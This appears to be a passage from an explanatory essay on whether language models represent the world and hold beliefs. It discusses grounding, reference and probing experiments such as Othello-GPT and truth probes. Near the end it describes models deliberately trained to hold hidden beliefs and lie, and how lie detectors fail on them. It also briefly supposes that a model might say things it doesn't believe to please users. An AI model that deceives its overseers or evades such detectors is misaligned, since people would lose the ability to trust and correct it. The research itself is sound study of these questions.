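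Designers can also give a state its function, as an engineer does when she fits a fuel gauge. Engineers intend a chatbot to answer accurately, but they don't normally choose what a particular pattern of activation will stand for. If these patterns have functions, they mostly get them from training.

### The vector grounding problem

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) apply this approach to language models. Harnad used his Chinese–Chinese dictionary to ask how symbols inside a computer could mean anything except to the people who read them. A language model works with vectors, which are long lists of numbers, but if the model learned only from text, it is just as hard to see what connects its vectors to the world.

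Researchers use "grounding" for at least five kinds of connection. The table shows what each would involve for a state associated with the word "lemon".

| Kind of grounding | What the state connects to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | The things it represents | Lemons |
| Sensorimotor | Sensory and motor states | The taste of a lemon, or the movement of squeezing one |
| Relational | Representations of other words | "Sour" and "yellow" |
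| Communicative | Other speakers' usage | A cook and a guest settling which fruit they mean |
| Epistemic | A body of knowledge | An encyclopedia's entry on lemons |

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding solves the problem, because no other kind connects a state to what it is about. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, considers the problem unsolved but agrees that referential grounding is the kind that matters.

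Others think relational grounding may be enough. Millière and Buckner describe an argument by Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill that "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful although they lack clear referents. On this view, such words get their meaning from their place in a web of concepts, which a model could learn from text. But in Ned Block's original version of this theory, the web also connected to the senses and to behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that relations between symbols may be enough for "and" and "or", but they require something more for most other words because, as Newman had shown, matching structures are too easy to find.

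For a state formed by text to represent something outside language, it also needs a chain of causes connecting it to that thing and a history of selection. The causes run through the training text, since Kigali affected what people wrote about it. Even word order can reflect the world, because people tend to report events in the order they happened, as in "Veni, vidi, vici".

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that an indirect link through other people's writing can be enough, since most people have never been near enriched uranium but can still think about it because they have heard or read about it. Goldstein and Levinstein add that a barometer's reading carries information about a coming storm even though neither causes the other, since a drop in air pressure causes both. In a later blog post, also titled *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière concede the substantial difference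 that people rely on indirect links for only some of what they represent, while a text-trained model relies on them for everything.

A long chain can still carry information if the people along the chain don't distort it too much, but it also carries information about those people. What a writer says about Kigali depends on both the city and the writer's beliefs about it, so a state that carries information about Kigali also carries information about people's opinions of it. The frog's state was similarly ambiguous between flies and bees, and only a function could resolve the ambiguity.

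### What training selects for

Predicting the next token seems unlikely to give a state the function of tracking the world. Millière and Buckner trace this doubt to a 2021 paper by the philosopher Patrick Butlin. An example shows why it is reasonable. Nobody standing on the Moon could see the Great Wall of China with the naked eye, but suppose that 80 per cent of the pages that discuss the question say that someone could. Two networks have to predict whether a page will say yes or no:

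| Network | Probability it gives to "yes" | Average loss on the pages | Chance of a true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the pages | 0.8 | 0.50 | 20 per cent |
| Follows the facts | 0.1 | 1.86 | 90 per cent |

Pretraining lowers the loss, so it favours the network that repeats the popular mistake.

Goldstein and Levinstein reply that representing the world can be a means of predicting words. Some grasp of physics, for instance, helps a model predict the text of a physics textbook. They hold that training can give a state a function, as natural selection can, even though mutations are random and training adjusts the weights specifically to reduce the loss.

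They are right that a means can have a function. Natural selection favoured frogs that left more offspring, and catching flies was a means to that. But a network can lower its loss by tracking what writers believed, even when they were wrong, whereas no frog left more offspring by tracking what other frogs believed about flies. Pretraining therefore gives a clear reason to say that a state tracks the world only where the text and the world agree.

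In a board game, the goals of predicting the text and tracking the pieces agree completely if every recorded game follows the rules. Coelho Mollo and Millière tentatively suggest that predicting text may be enough for a network to represent things outside language in domains like this. A network trained on lists of legal moves has to predict which moves could come next, and these depend on where the pieces are. Training would therefore preserve a state that tracks the pieces because it tracks them.

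For other subjects, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on fine-tuning. When this later training rewards true answers, an answer's success depends on the facts. Training then keeps the internal states that help the model answer truly because they carry information about the facts, and so those states acquire the function of carrying it. In the Great Wall example, such training would favour the network that follows the facts.

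Pretraining will already have formed most of these states, but they can acquire new functions later, as biological traits can. Feathers, for example, probably kept some dinosaurs warm before they helped any of their descendants fly.

Human ratings make it harder to say what training selects for. A rater who thinks the Great Wall is visible from the Moon will reward the wrong answer, and a rater may also like an answer because it is flattering. A state that survives this training might represent the facts or what raters will approve of. This resembles the question of whether a state in a frog's brain represents flies or small, dark, moving objects.

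Raters who know the subject or look it up mostly approve of true answers, which is some reason to say that the state represents the facts. The case is stronger when the reward doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, as when a program has to pass a test. But neither kind of training covers every subject. If developers rewarded a model for thousands of true answers but never asked it about Karisimbi, it is unclear whether its state for that volcano has gained a function too. It might have, if the training strengthened some general process that draws on accurate states rather than popular errors.

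Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that a model might track whatever matters for prediction or reward, so its representations might not match human concepts at all. For example, a state might represent something like "the city most reference books would name", rather than a string of letters or simply Kigali.

### Cameras and bodies

If selection matters this much, senses may matter less than people expect. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a "sensorigraph" that records a person's sensory inputs and movements over a lifetime. Engineers would then train a network, the S-model, to predict how such recordings continue. The S-model would learn to associate the word "lemon" with a colour, a taste and hand movements, so it would have as much sensorimotor grounding as anything could.

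But the S-model has only learned to predict recordings, as a language model learns to predict text, and it has never interacted with a lemon either. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that rich sensory data isn't sufficient for referential grounding. It isn't necessary either, because a model trained only on text could meet both of their conditions. They accept that the recordings contain far more information about the world than text does, but treat this as a difference of degree.

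The difference between recordings and text may be important, because a recording, like a photograph, doesn't depend on what people believe in the way that writing does. A network that predicted recordings well could still be tracking only patterns in them, but it would need to track people's errors less than a language model does.

Giving a language model a body doesn't automatically help its states represent things outside language. Coelho Mollo and Millière consider a language model that turns spoken orders into simple commands for a robot. The model's states gain no new content just because the robot moves. Newer systems, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, differ because their training combines images, language and records of movement with success at physical tasks. Training preserves some of their states because they help the robot act successfully. On this account, a body helps when it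 plays a part in training, rather than just being attached to the model afterwards.

### From representations to beliefs

Goldstein and Levinstein take five conditions from different theories of representation. To represent something, an internal state may have to carry information, cause behaviour, take part in something like ordinary reasoning, share the structure of what it represents, or come from a process of selection. They argue that language models meet all five, based mainly on experiments that read and alter activations. They admit that the conditions come in degrees and that even a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of them to some extent.

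Goldstein and Levinstein reach no firm verdict on whether language models have beliefs and desires. A belief usually helps someone act on a desire. For example, a hungry person who believes the shop closes at six will hurry to get there. A chatbot's behaviour can change when a user rewords a question, which makes it hard to say what the chatbot believes or wants. Goldstein and Levinstein think this instability may be the most serious threat to the view that language models have beliefs.

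They offer two possible replies. Each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own beliefs, so the agent that plays chess in one conversation needn't share the aims of the agent that writes a poem in another. Or the model might have a stable aim, such as pleasing the user, and say things it doesn't believe to achieve it. The second reply makes a model's beliefs very hard to discover, since almost any answer the model gave would be consistent with that reply.

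Programs that use language models to write software provide better evidence. They break a task into parts, run tests and change their plans when a test fails. Beliefs about the code and a desire to finish the job would explain this behavior well. Goldstein and Levinstein still leave the question open, partly because the user sets the goal and each session typically starts without memory of earlier ones.

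### Borrowed names

One can also ask whether a chatbot's words refer to anything, and one answer doesn't require a theory of internal states. In lectures in 1970, the philosopher Saul Kripke argued that a name refers to someone because of its history. Parents name a baby, other people pick up the name and pass it on, and someone who learns it much later can refer to that person while knowing almost nothing about him. Kripke said that people who know only that Richard Feynman was some sort of physicist still refer to him when they use his name, even though that description fits other physicists too. Putnam made a similar point about kinds of things. He admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" referred to elms because other speakers could tell them apart.

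Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen apply these arguments to language models, as Millière and Buckner explain. If ignorance doesn't stop a person from referring to Feynman, it needn't stop a model, as long as the model counts as part of a community whose use of the name goes back to him. This would also answer the permutation argument for a model's words, because the history of the word "Kigali" goes back to a city and not to a lake.

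However, Kripke held that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from. A man who hears about Napoleon and gives the name to his pet aardvark isn't using it to refer to the emperor. It is unclear whether language models can have such intentions, and Millière and Buckner cite Gary Ostertag for this challenge.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, take the objection further. In one of their examples, Sita sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is an animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, so they think she means that. But most people would say that Sita's remark was false, which suggests that her intention determined what "bat" meant. If a speaker had no intentions, nothing would determine what the word meant.

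Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that this applies to every word, because any string of sounds or letters could mean anything in some possible language. In Canada "There is something in the boot" is about footwear, but in Britain it may be about a car, and the speaker's intention settles which variety of English she is using. They think that language models have no such intentions, so their output is, strictly speaking, meaningless, although people can still learn from it.

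The bat example shows that something about the speaker has to select one meaning, but something other than an intention might do this. A chatbot that mentions a bat and then describes its wings uses the word differently from one that then describes its handle. If an internal state explains the difference, that state does at least part of what Sita's intention does.

Steffen Koch defends a related view. According to Millière and Buckner, he argues that a model's design can replace the intention to preserve reference, because developers build models to reproduce the ways people already use words. Jessica Pepp argues that no such intention is needed. She points to children's use of language and to cases where people refer to someone involuntarily, as when a man accidentally says his former wife's name at the altar. She concludes that mechanical repetition can pass on reference.

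Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald compare language models to libraries. On their view, which they call bibliotechnism, a model's output gets its meaning from the human writing it derives from. A photocopied letter means what the original meant, even though the photocopier has no intentions. But models also seem to invent names. Suppose a model draws a castle out of keyboard characters and calls one tower "Morwick". Nobody has used that name for that tower before, so the model can't have inherited the name's reference from human writing. Lederman and Mahowald respond that a model may have intentions if attributing them is the most workable way to explain its behaviour. Pepp suggests that it might instead have a simpler ability to keep a particular thing in mind.

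These replies make it plausible that a chatbot's word "Kigali" refers to Kigali. They don't show that the chatbot thinks about Kigali, because the name on a photocopy also refers to the city. Goldstein and Levinstein describe the opposite case, in which a person who doesn't know French reads French sentences aloud phonetically. She has beliefs whether or not her sentences mean anything. Only the replies that credit a model with intentions or with having things in mind imply that it thinks about the world, and they need separate support for attributing these to it.

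### Having content and having evidence

*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) raises the question of what referential grounding achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. Coelho Mollo and Millière make only a limited claim for grounding, since they say a system can have states with content without having a mind or understanding language. Grounding contributes to the argument from rationality by making beliefs about the world possible.

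Stoljar and Zhang's argument also requires that a model could represent things outside language, since a model that couldn't represent Rwanda would have no unsupported beliefs about it. An account of how a model's states could be about Rwanda therefore makes R2 easier to understand, but doesn't refute it. A woman who dreams of six numbers and believes they will win the lottery has a belief about the lottery, even though her dream is no evidence for it.

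A state can meet the information condition without giving the model the missing evidence. A state that carries information about a fact makes the fact more probable only for someone who knows about the state. For example, a scientist can use a tree's rings as evidence of an old drought, even though the tree can't. Similarly, researchers who find a state that tracks Rwanda's capital can learn from it even if the model has no evidence about the capital.

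To defeat R2, a critic has to show that a model's premises are mostly about the world and support its conclusions. Representations of things outside language make this possible. For example, if a state about Kigali helps to produce a conclusion about where the French embassy is, that state could be a premise in a correct inference. The critic has to show that, if the model has beliefs, states like this one are better candidates for its premises than states about how often words occur together. She doesn't have to prove that the state is a belief, because R2 already supposes that the model thinks.

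A critic of the argument might also claim that the model never inferred its beliefs about the world from word statistics. This fits well with the vector grounding account, on which training preserved a state because it carried useful information. The model need not have believed anything about tokens for that to happen. Goldstein and Levinstein consider the possibility that representations stored in a model's frozen weights are not rationally required to respond to evidence. They would then be arational, but the model could still use them in reasoning.

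Some ways of representing the world would still involve inference from words. Goldstein and Levinstein also suggest that a capable enough model could form hypotheses about whatever produced its text, much as Chalmers's thinker/talkers could. The model's conclusions would then be reasonable only if it knew enough about how people come to write what they do.

R2 would still be true of a model that didn't infer its beliefs from word statistics but never reasoned from them either, because it would make no correct inferences. R2 would be false if the model reasoned well from its beliefs, like someone who has forgotten how she learned that Kigali is Rwanda's capital but can still work out where to find the embassy.

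## Experiments on what text-trained models represent

Researchers can look inside a language model for states that carry information about Kigali, or anything else people write about. An experiment can give evidence that a state carries information without giving evidence that the model uses it or has a well-founded belief.

### Reading a network's activity

A probe is a small program that researchers train to read one feature from a network's activations. Suppose they want to know whether a language model registers which hemisphere a city is in. They run the names of 1,000 cities through the model and, for each name, copy out the numbers that one layer computes. They train the probe on 800 of these lists, together with the right answers, and test it on the other 200. A linear probe, the simplest kind, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Here is how one might treat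 three cities if each list had only three numbers and training had settled on the weights 2, −1 and 0.5. (The numbers are invented, and real lists run to thousands.)

| City | Activations | Calculation | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo | 0.9, 0.2, 0.4 | 1.8 − 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.8 | North |
| Kigali | 0.1, 0.4, −0.2 | 0.2 − 0.4 − 0.1 = −0.3 | South |
| Lima | −0.5, 0.6, 0.2 | −1.0 − 0.6 + 0.1 = −1.5 | South |

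The probe never receives the city's name. If it gets most of the 200 new cities right, the activations carry information about hemispheres.

The probe might have learned much of the task itself, since it was trained on the right answers. Researchers therefore keep probes simple and test them on an untrained network with random weights. If a probe does just as well there, its success doesn't depend on what the network learned.

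The model might also not use the information the probe finds. To test this, researchers change the activations and see whether the output changes to match, as Wu and colleagues did. Millière and Buckner describe an experiment in which a model got worse at matching verbs to their subjects when researchers erased the information about singular and plural from its activations.

### A board hidden in a list of moves

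An early and much-discussed experiment used the board game Othello. Two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs are then flipped to the player's colour. A record of the game lists only the squares played, as in "F5 D6 C3 D3 C4", and omits the colours and the flips.

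Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small network, Othello-GPT, on records of Othello games. It had one token for each of the 60 squares that start empty, and no information that the squares form a grid. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. It had not just memorised games, as shown by a second network that was trained without any games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, and still made illegal predictions only 0.02 per cent of the time.

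Li and colleagues then trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20 per cent of the time on the trained network, not much better than the 27 per cent on an untrained one. Slightly more complicated probes, with two layers, were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time on the trained network but more than 25 per cent on the untrained one.

Goldstein and Levinstein consider the sceptical explanation that the activations contained only the list of moves, and that the probe had learned the rules of Othello and computed the board from the moves. This is less likely because the untrained network's activations also preserve some information about the moves, yet the same kind of probe could not recover the board from them.

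Changing the network's activations gave stronger evidence. Suppose C4 is black, D4 and E4 are white, F4 is empty, and it is black's turn. Black can play F4, because that would trap the two white discs. If E4 were black, a disc on F4 would trap nothing in that row. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe read one square differently, without changing the list of moves. If the altered board allowed eight moves, for example, they took the network's eight most likely predictions and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them. The table gives the average number of these errors, along with results from a later experiment on the same network.

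| Change to one square | Errors if the network ignored the change | Errors after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: a board that legal play can reach | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Li and colleagues: a board that legal play cannot reach | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Later experiment: flip a disc | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Later experiment: remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |

The network's predictions nearly always fitted the altered board. This was true even for boards that no legal game could produce, so the network can't have memorized those predictions in training.

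In the later experiment, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*) found why linear probes had done so badly. The network represents a disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, so the labels swap after every turn. When the researchers labelled the squares "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead of by colour, linear probes were right up to 99.6 per cent of the time. The researchers could also flip a disc in the network's representation by adding a single vector to the activations at each layer. A probe's failure doesn't show that information is missing, because researchers may have looked for it in the wrong terms.

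Othello-GPT shows that a network trained only on strings can carry and use information about something the strings don't mention. It shows much less about how a model could learn an empirical fact from testimony, such as that Kigali is Rwanda's capital. The rules and the list of moves completely determine the board's state, so the network could recover it without relying on a writer who might be mistaken.

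A program generated the 20 million games, so there was no physical board. Newman's objection to Russell applies here too. The network's state has the structure of an Othello position, but wooden discs, coins or a diagram could have the same structure.

### Many small rules

A person who learns Othello learns one rule for flipping discs and applies it all over the board, but Othello-GPT apparently doesn't. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of a game, the network had often identified all the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the researchers could read the whole board. Changing the network's internal representation of the board still changed its predictions late in the game, so it seems to have had more than one way of finding legal moves.

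Researchers who studied the network's individual units in 2024 found narrow rules for particular squares. One unit becomes active when a player has just taken A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, and pushes the network towards treating B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule doesn't apply to the same pattern elsewhere on the board, and it sometimes gives wrong results that later layers have to correct. The researchers' best guess was that the network works out the board by adding up many such rules, although they couldn't exclude the possibility that it also uses a single simple method.

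A network's internal state can carry information about the board, and the network can use that information, even if it computes it in a messy way. The narrow rules are evidence only against the stronger claim that the network understood how Othello works.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) found that other networks also learn the board. They trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and matched the models' internal features to the board with up to 99 per cent accuracy without using labelled examples. This makes it less likely that the original result was a quirk of one network, but it is mainly further evidence that such networks carry information about the board.

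Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) report a negative result in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* after testing how trained networks learn something new. In the Othello version of the test, they randomly labelled each board 0 or 1, gave a network a few games with the labels of the resulting boards, and looked at how it labelled other games. A network that relied on the board position would give the same label to two games that reached the same position by different moves, and could give different labels to different positions. Instead, the networks tended to rely on which moves were legal next, and so to treat different boards alike when they allowed the same moves.

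The researchers also tried planets. They simulated planets orbiting a sun according to Newton's laws and trained a network to predict their positions, which it did accurately even for solar systems it had never seen. Under Newton's law of gravitation, the force between two bodies is

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A planet twice as far from its sun therefore feels a quarter of the force. The researchers gave the network a small set of examples with the correct forces and trained it to predict the rest. If it had been predicting orbits by keeping track of masses and distances, a few examples should have been enough. Its predictions were poor. When the researchers searched for a formula that fitted them, they got one that made no physical sense, and they got different formulas for different samples of solar systems.

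Kepler also predicted orbits without a theory of gravity, so the network's success at prediction was not good evidence that it had one. The result doesn't directly apply to chatbots, because the network was trained only on coordinates, while a chatbot's training text states Newton's law in thousands of places.

The two sets of findings about Othello are compatible, because a network can use its representation of the board to predict legal moves but rely on something else when it learns a new task. People can use their beliefs for new tasks, so a state that helps only with the task it was learned for is a weak candidate for a premise in the embassy inference.

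### Maps and dates

No rule determines where Kigali is, so a text-only model can learn its location only from what people have written. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tested whether Llama-2, a family of language models that Meta had trained on ordinary text, represents locations and dates. They ran place names through each model and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from the activations. They also trained probes to predict when historical figures died and when songs, films and books came out.

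The table gives results for the largest model, which has 70 billion weights. An R² of 1 means the probe predicted new examples perfectly, and 0 means it did no better than always guessing the average.

| What the probe predicted | Number of names or titles | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Location of places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.911 |
| Location of places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.864 |
| Location of places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.359 |
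| Year of death of historical figures | 37,539 | 0.835 |
| Release date of songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.885 |
| Publication date of news headlines | 28,389 | 0.746 |

The worldwide figure is less impressive than it looks if the model has no map and only sorts places by country. The probe could then learn each country's average position and predict it for every place in that country. It would put Moscow and Vladivostok in the same spot.

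To check this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time when they trained the probe. They measured its error for each place as the share of all places that the probe put closer to the correct spot than it put that place. Chance would give 0.5. The average error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 for places in countries left out of training, which is much worse but still far better than chance. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong position. The researchers called this weak evidence that the model has learned something like a map, since the model might instead sort places into groups that don't follow national borders.

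Gurnee and Tegmark tested whether the model uses these features by changing the activations of individual neurons. They gave the smallest Llama-2 model the title and creator of a famous song, film or book, followed by "was written in 19", and fixed the activation of one neuron that tracked release dates. Different values led the model to predict different decades. They also switched off a neuron that tracked places. In one passage about Mount Etna, this raised the loss on the word "Europe" by 1.97, so the model gave the word about a seventh of its previous probability (e^1.97 ≈ 7.2).

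The passage about Etna was among the ten worst affected, so it doesn't show how much the neuron matters in general. The probes show that Llama-2 contains a lot of information about places and dates, and the neuron experiments show that the model uses some of it. Gurnee and Tegmark conjecture that these features belong to a fuller model of the world, but say they have not shown this.

These results don't show whether the model has good evidence for its geography. Max Louwerse and Nick Benesh reported in 2012 that the text of *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the layout of Middle-earth, which J. R. R. Tolkien invented. If a model had an internal map of Middle-earth, a probe might read it as accurately as a map of Rwanda. To show that a model responds to evidence about which places exist, researchers would have to find that it treats the two maps differently, for instance by predicting flights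 to Kigali but not to Mordor.

### Probes for truth

If a model believes some statements and disbelieves others, its activations might differ between the two. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested two ways of finding such a difference in a version of LLaMA with about 30 billion weights.

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell proposed training a probe on statements labelled true or false, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "The hyena has a freshwater habitat". Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on several topics and tested them on another. The probes did fairly well until the researchers added negations, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The ranges below cover three layers of the model.

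| Statements in the test | Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | Plain statements on other topics | 81–83 per cent |
| Negated scientific facts | Plain statements on other topics | 37–41 per cent |
| Negated scientific facts | Plain statements on every topic, plus negated statements about companies | 53–60 per cent |

About half the negated statements were true, so guessing would have scored around 50 per cent. A probe that ignored the word "doesn't" would have scored only about 18 per cent, because it would have got the negation wrong whenever it got the original right. The probes had apparently detected something that correlates with truth in plain statements but not in negated ones.

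Collin Burns and colleagues had proposed another method, which needs no labels. It looks for a probe that gives a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to 1 without both being near 0.5. If p₊ is the probability for the statement and p₋ the probability for its negation, training the probe minimises

(1 − p₊ − p₋)² + (the smaller of p₊ and p₋)²

Suppose a probe gives 0.97 to every statement without a "not" and 0.03 to every statement with one. Its loss is 0² + 0.03² = 0.0009, which is almost perfect, although it only detects the word "not" and will be right about a statement's truth only about half the time. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes did roughly this in two of the three layers reported, and the probes' accuracy across training runs was between 50 and 57 per cent.

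Better training data might solve the problem with negation, but Levinstein and Herrmann argue that a subtler problem would remain. Researchers can label only statements whose truth is fairly well settled, and most of those are also widely believed. A probe could therefore score well by detecting whether a statement is commonly believed, then misclassify a common misconception, such as the one about the Great Wall of China's visibility from space. Requiring coherence wouldn't rule this out either, because the probability that a statement is both true and commonly believed and the probability that it isn't both also add up to 1.

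Even an accurate probe might not measure what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. This person can make excellent forecasts by reversing the uncle's advice, but those forecasts aren't the uncle's beliefs, because he invests according to his own predictions. Similarly, a probe's reading is a poor guide to a model's beliefs if the model never uses the information the probe detects.

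Levinstein and Herrmann leave open whether models have beliefs, which they think experiments should settle. The failure of these probes undermines one piece of evidence that models have beliefs, but it doesn't support R2, which says that a thinking model would believe things for bad reasons.

Later probes have done better in some tests. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) trained probes on statements in plain text and then applied them to other statements in chat format. Given one true statement and one false one, the probe for Llama 3.3 70B scored the true one higher 92 per cent of the time, and the probe for Qwen 3 8B did so 99 per cent of the time. The researchers warn that their probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is rather than belief. They also trained a probe to detect falsehoods that people believed in some past period, and found its readings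 almost independent of the truth probe's. This suggests that a model can carry information about what people once thought separately from information about what is true, although it doesn't show that the model uses the difference to decide what to believe.

### Models trained to say the opposite

To test whether a detector reads beliefs, researchers need a model that they know believes the opposite of what it says. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained thirteen models to have hidden beliefs, checked for those beliefs in the models' written reasoning, and confirmed that they carried over to tasks the models hadn't trained on. Cooney then tried four lie detectors: two probes that read activations, one detector that used token probabilities, and a judge that read the written reasoning.

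He also tested the detectors on lies that prompts had induced in 31 publicly available models, which had between 2 billion and 1 trillion weights. All four detectors worked better on more capable models. On the thirteen specially trained models, however, the probes and the detector based on token probabilities did much worse. Only the judge still did well, with an accuracy of 0.82 when lies and honest answers counted equally, partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that showed up in the written reasoning. He concluded that current lie detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what models believe.

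This result is a setback for anyone who hopes to read beliefs directly from activations. It isn't evidence that the beliefs were absent, because the experiment assumes that the thirteen models had them. The experiment also doesn't test whether the beliefs had any support, because Cooney trained the models to have them.

### States that could serve as premises

Some experiments bear more closely on reasoning because they examine how a model's apparent beliefs relate to its other answers and behaviour. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) trained probes on outside collections of true and false statements and applied them to models' own answers. The probe readings sometimes failed to match whether an answer was correct, but they helped predict whether the model would retract it. The researchers therefore suggested that the probes measure a model's own judgement of an answer rather than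 its truth. According to *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), larger models also answer related questions more consistently. This is evidence of coherence, but not of well-supported beliefs.

A belief should change in response to evidence but not irrelevant information. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) found that the readings of probes for truth depend on the sentences that come before a statement, which is what one would expect if a model took evidence into account. But Gurnee and Tegmark found that their probes for location became noticeably less accurate when they put ten random tokens in front of each place name, although random tokens are no evidence about where a place is.

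In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published an experiment that bears more directly on R2. They asked the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". They found a group of features inside the model that were associated with Texas and helped produce the answer. When they replaced these with features associated with California, the model answered "Sacramento".

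The Texas features therefore functioned somewhat like a premise. They represented an intermediate fact that the question hadn't stated, and changing them changed the conclusion accordingly. The researchers also found a more direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin", which looks like a stored association, so the model seems to have used both routes. If the model has beliefs, the step through Texas is a good candidate for a correct inference by Stoljar and Zhang's definition, because its premises would be about a city and a state and would support the conclusion.

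R2 concerns most of a model's inferences, so one such step doesn't refute it. The Anthropic researchers reported that their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so nobody yet knows how typical the Dallas example is.
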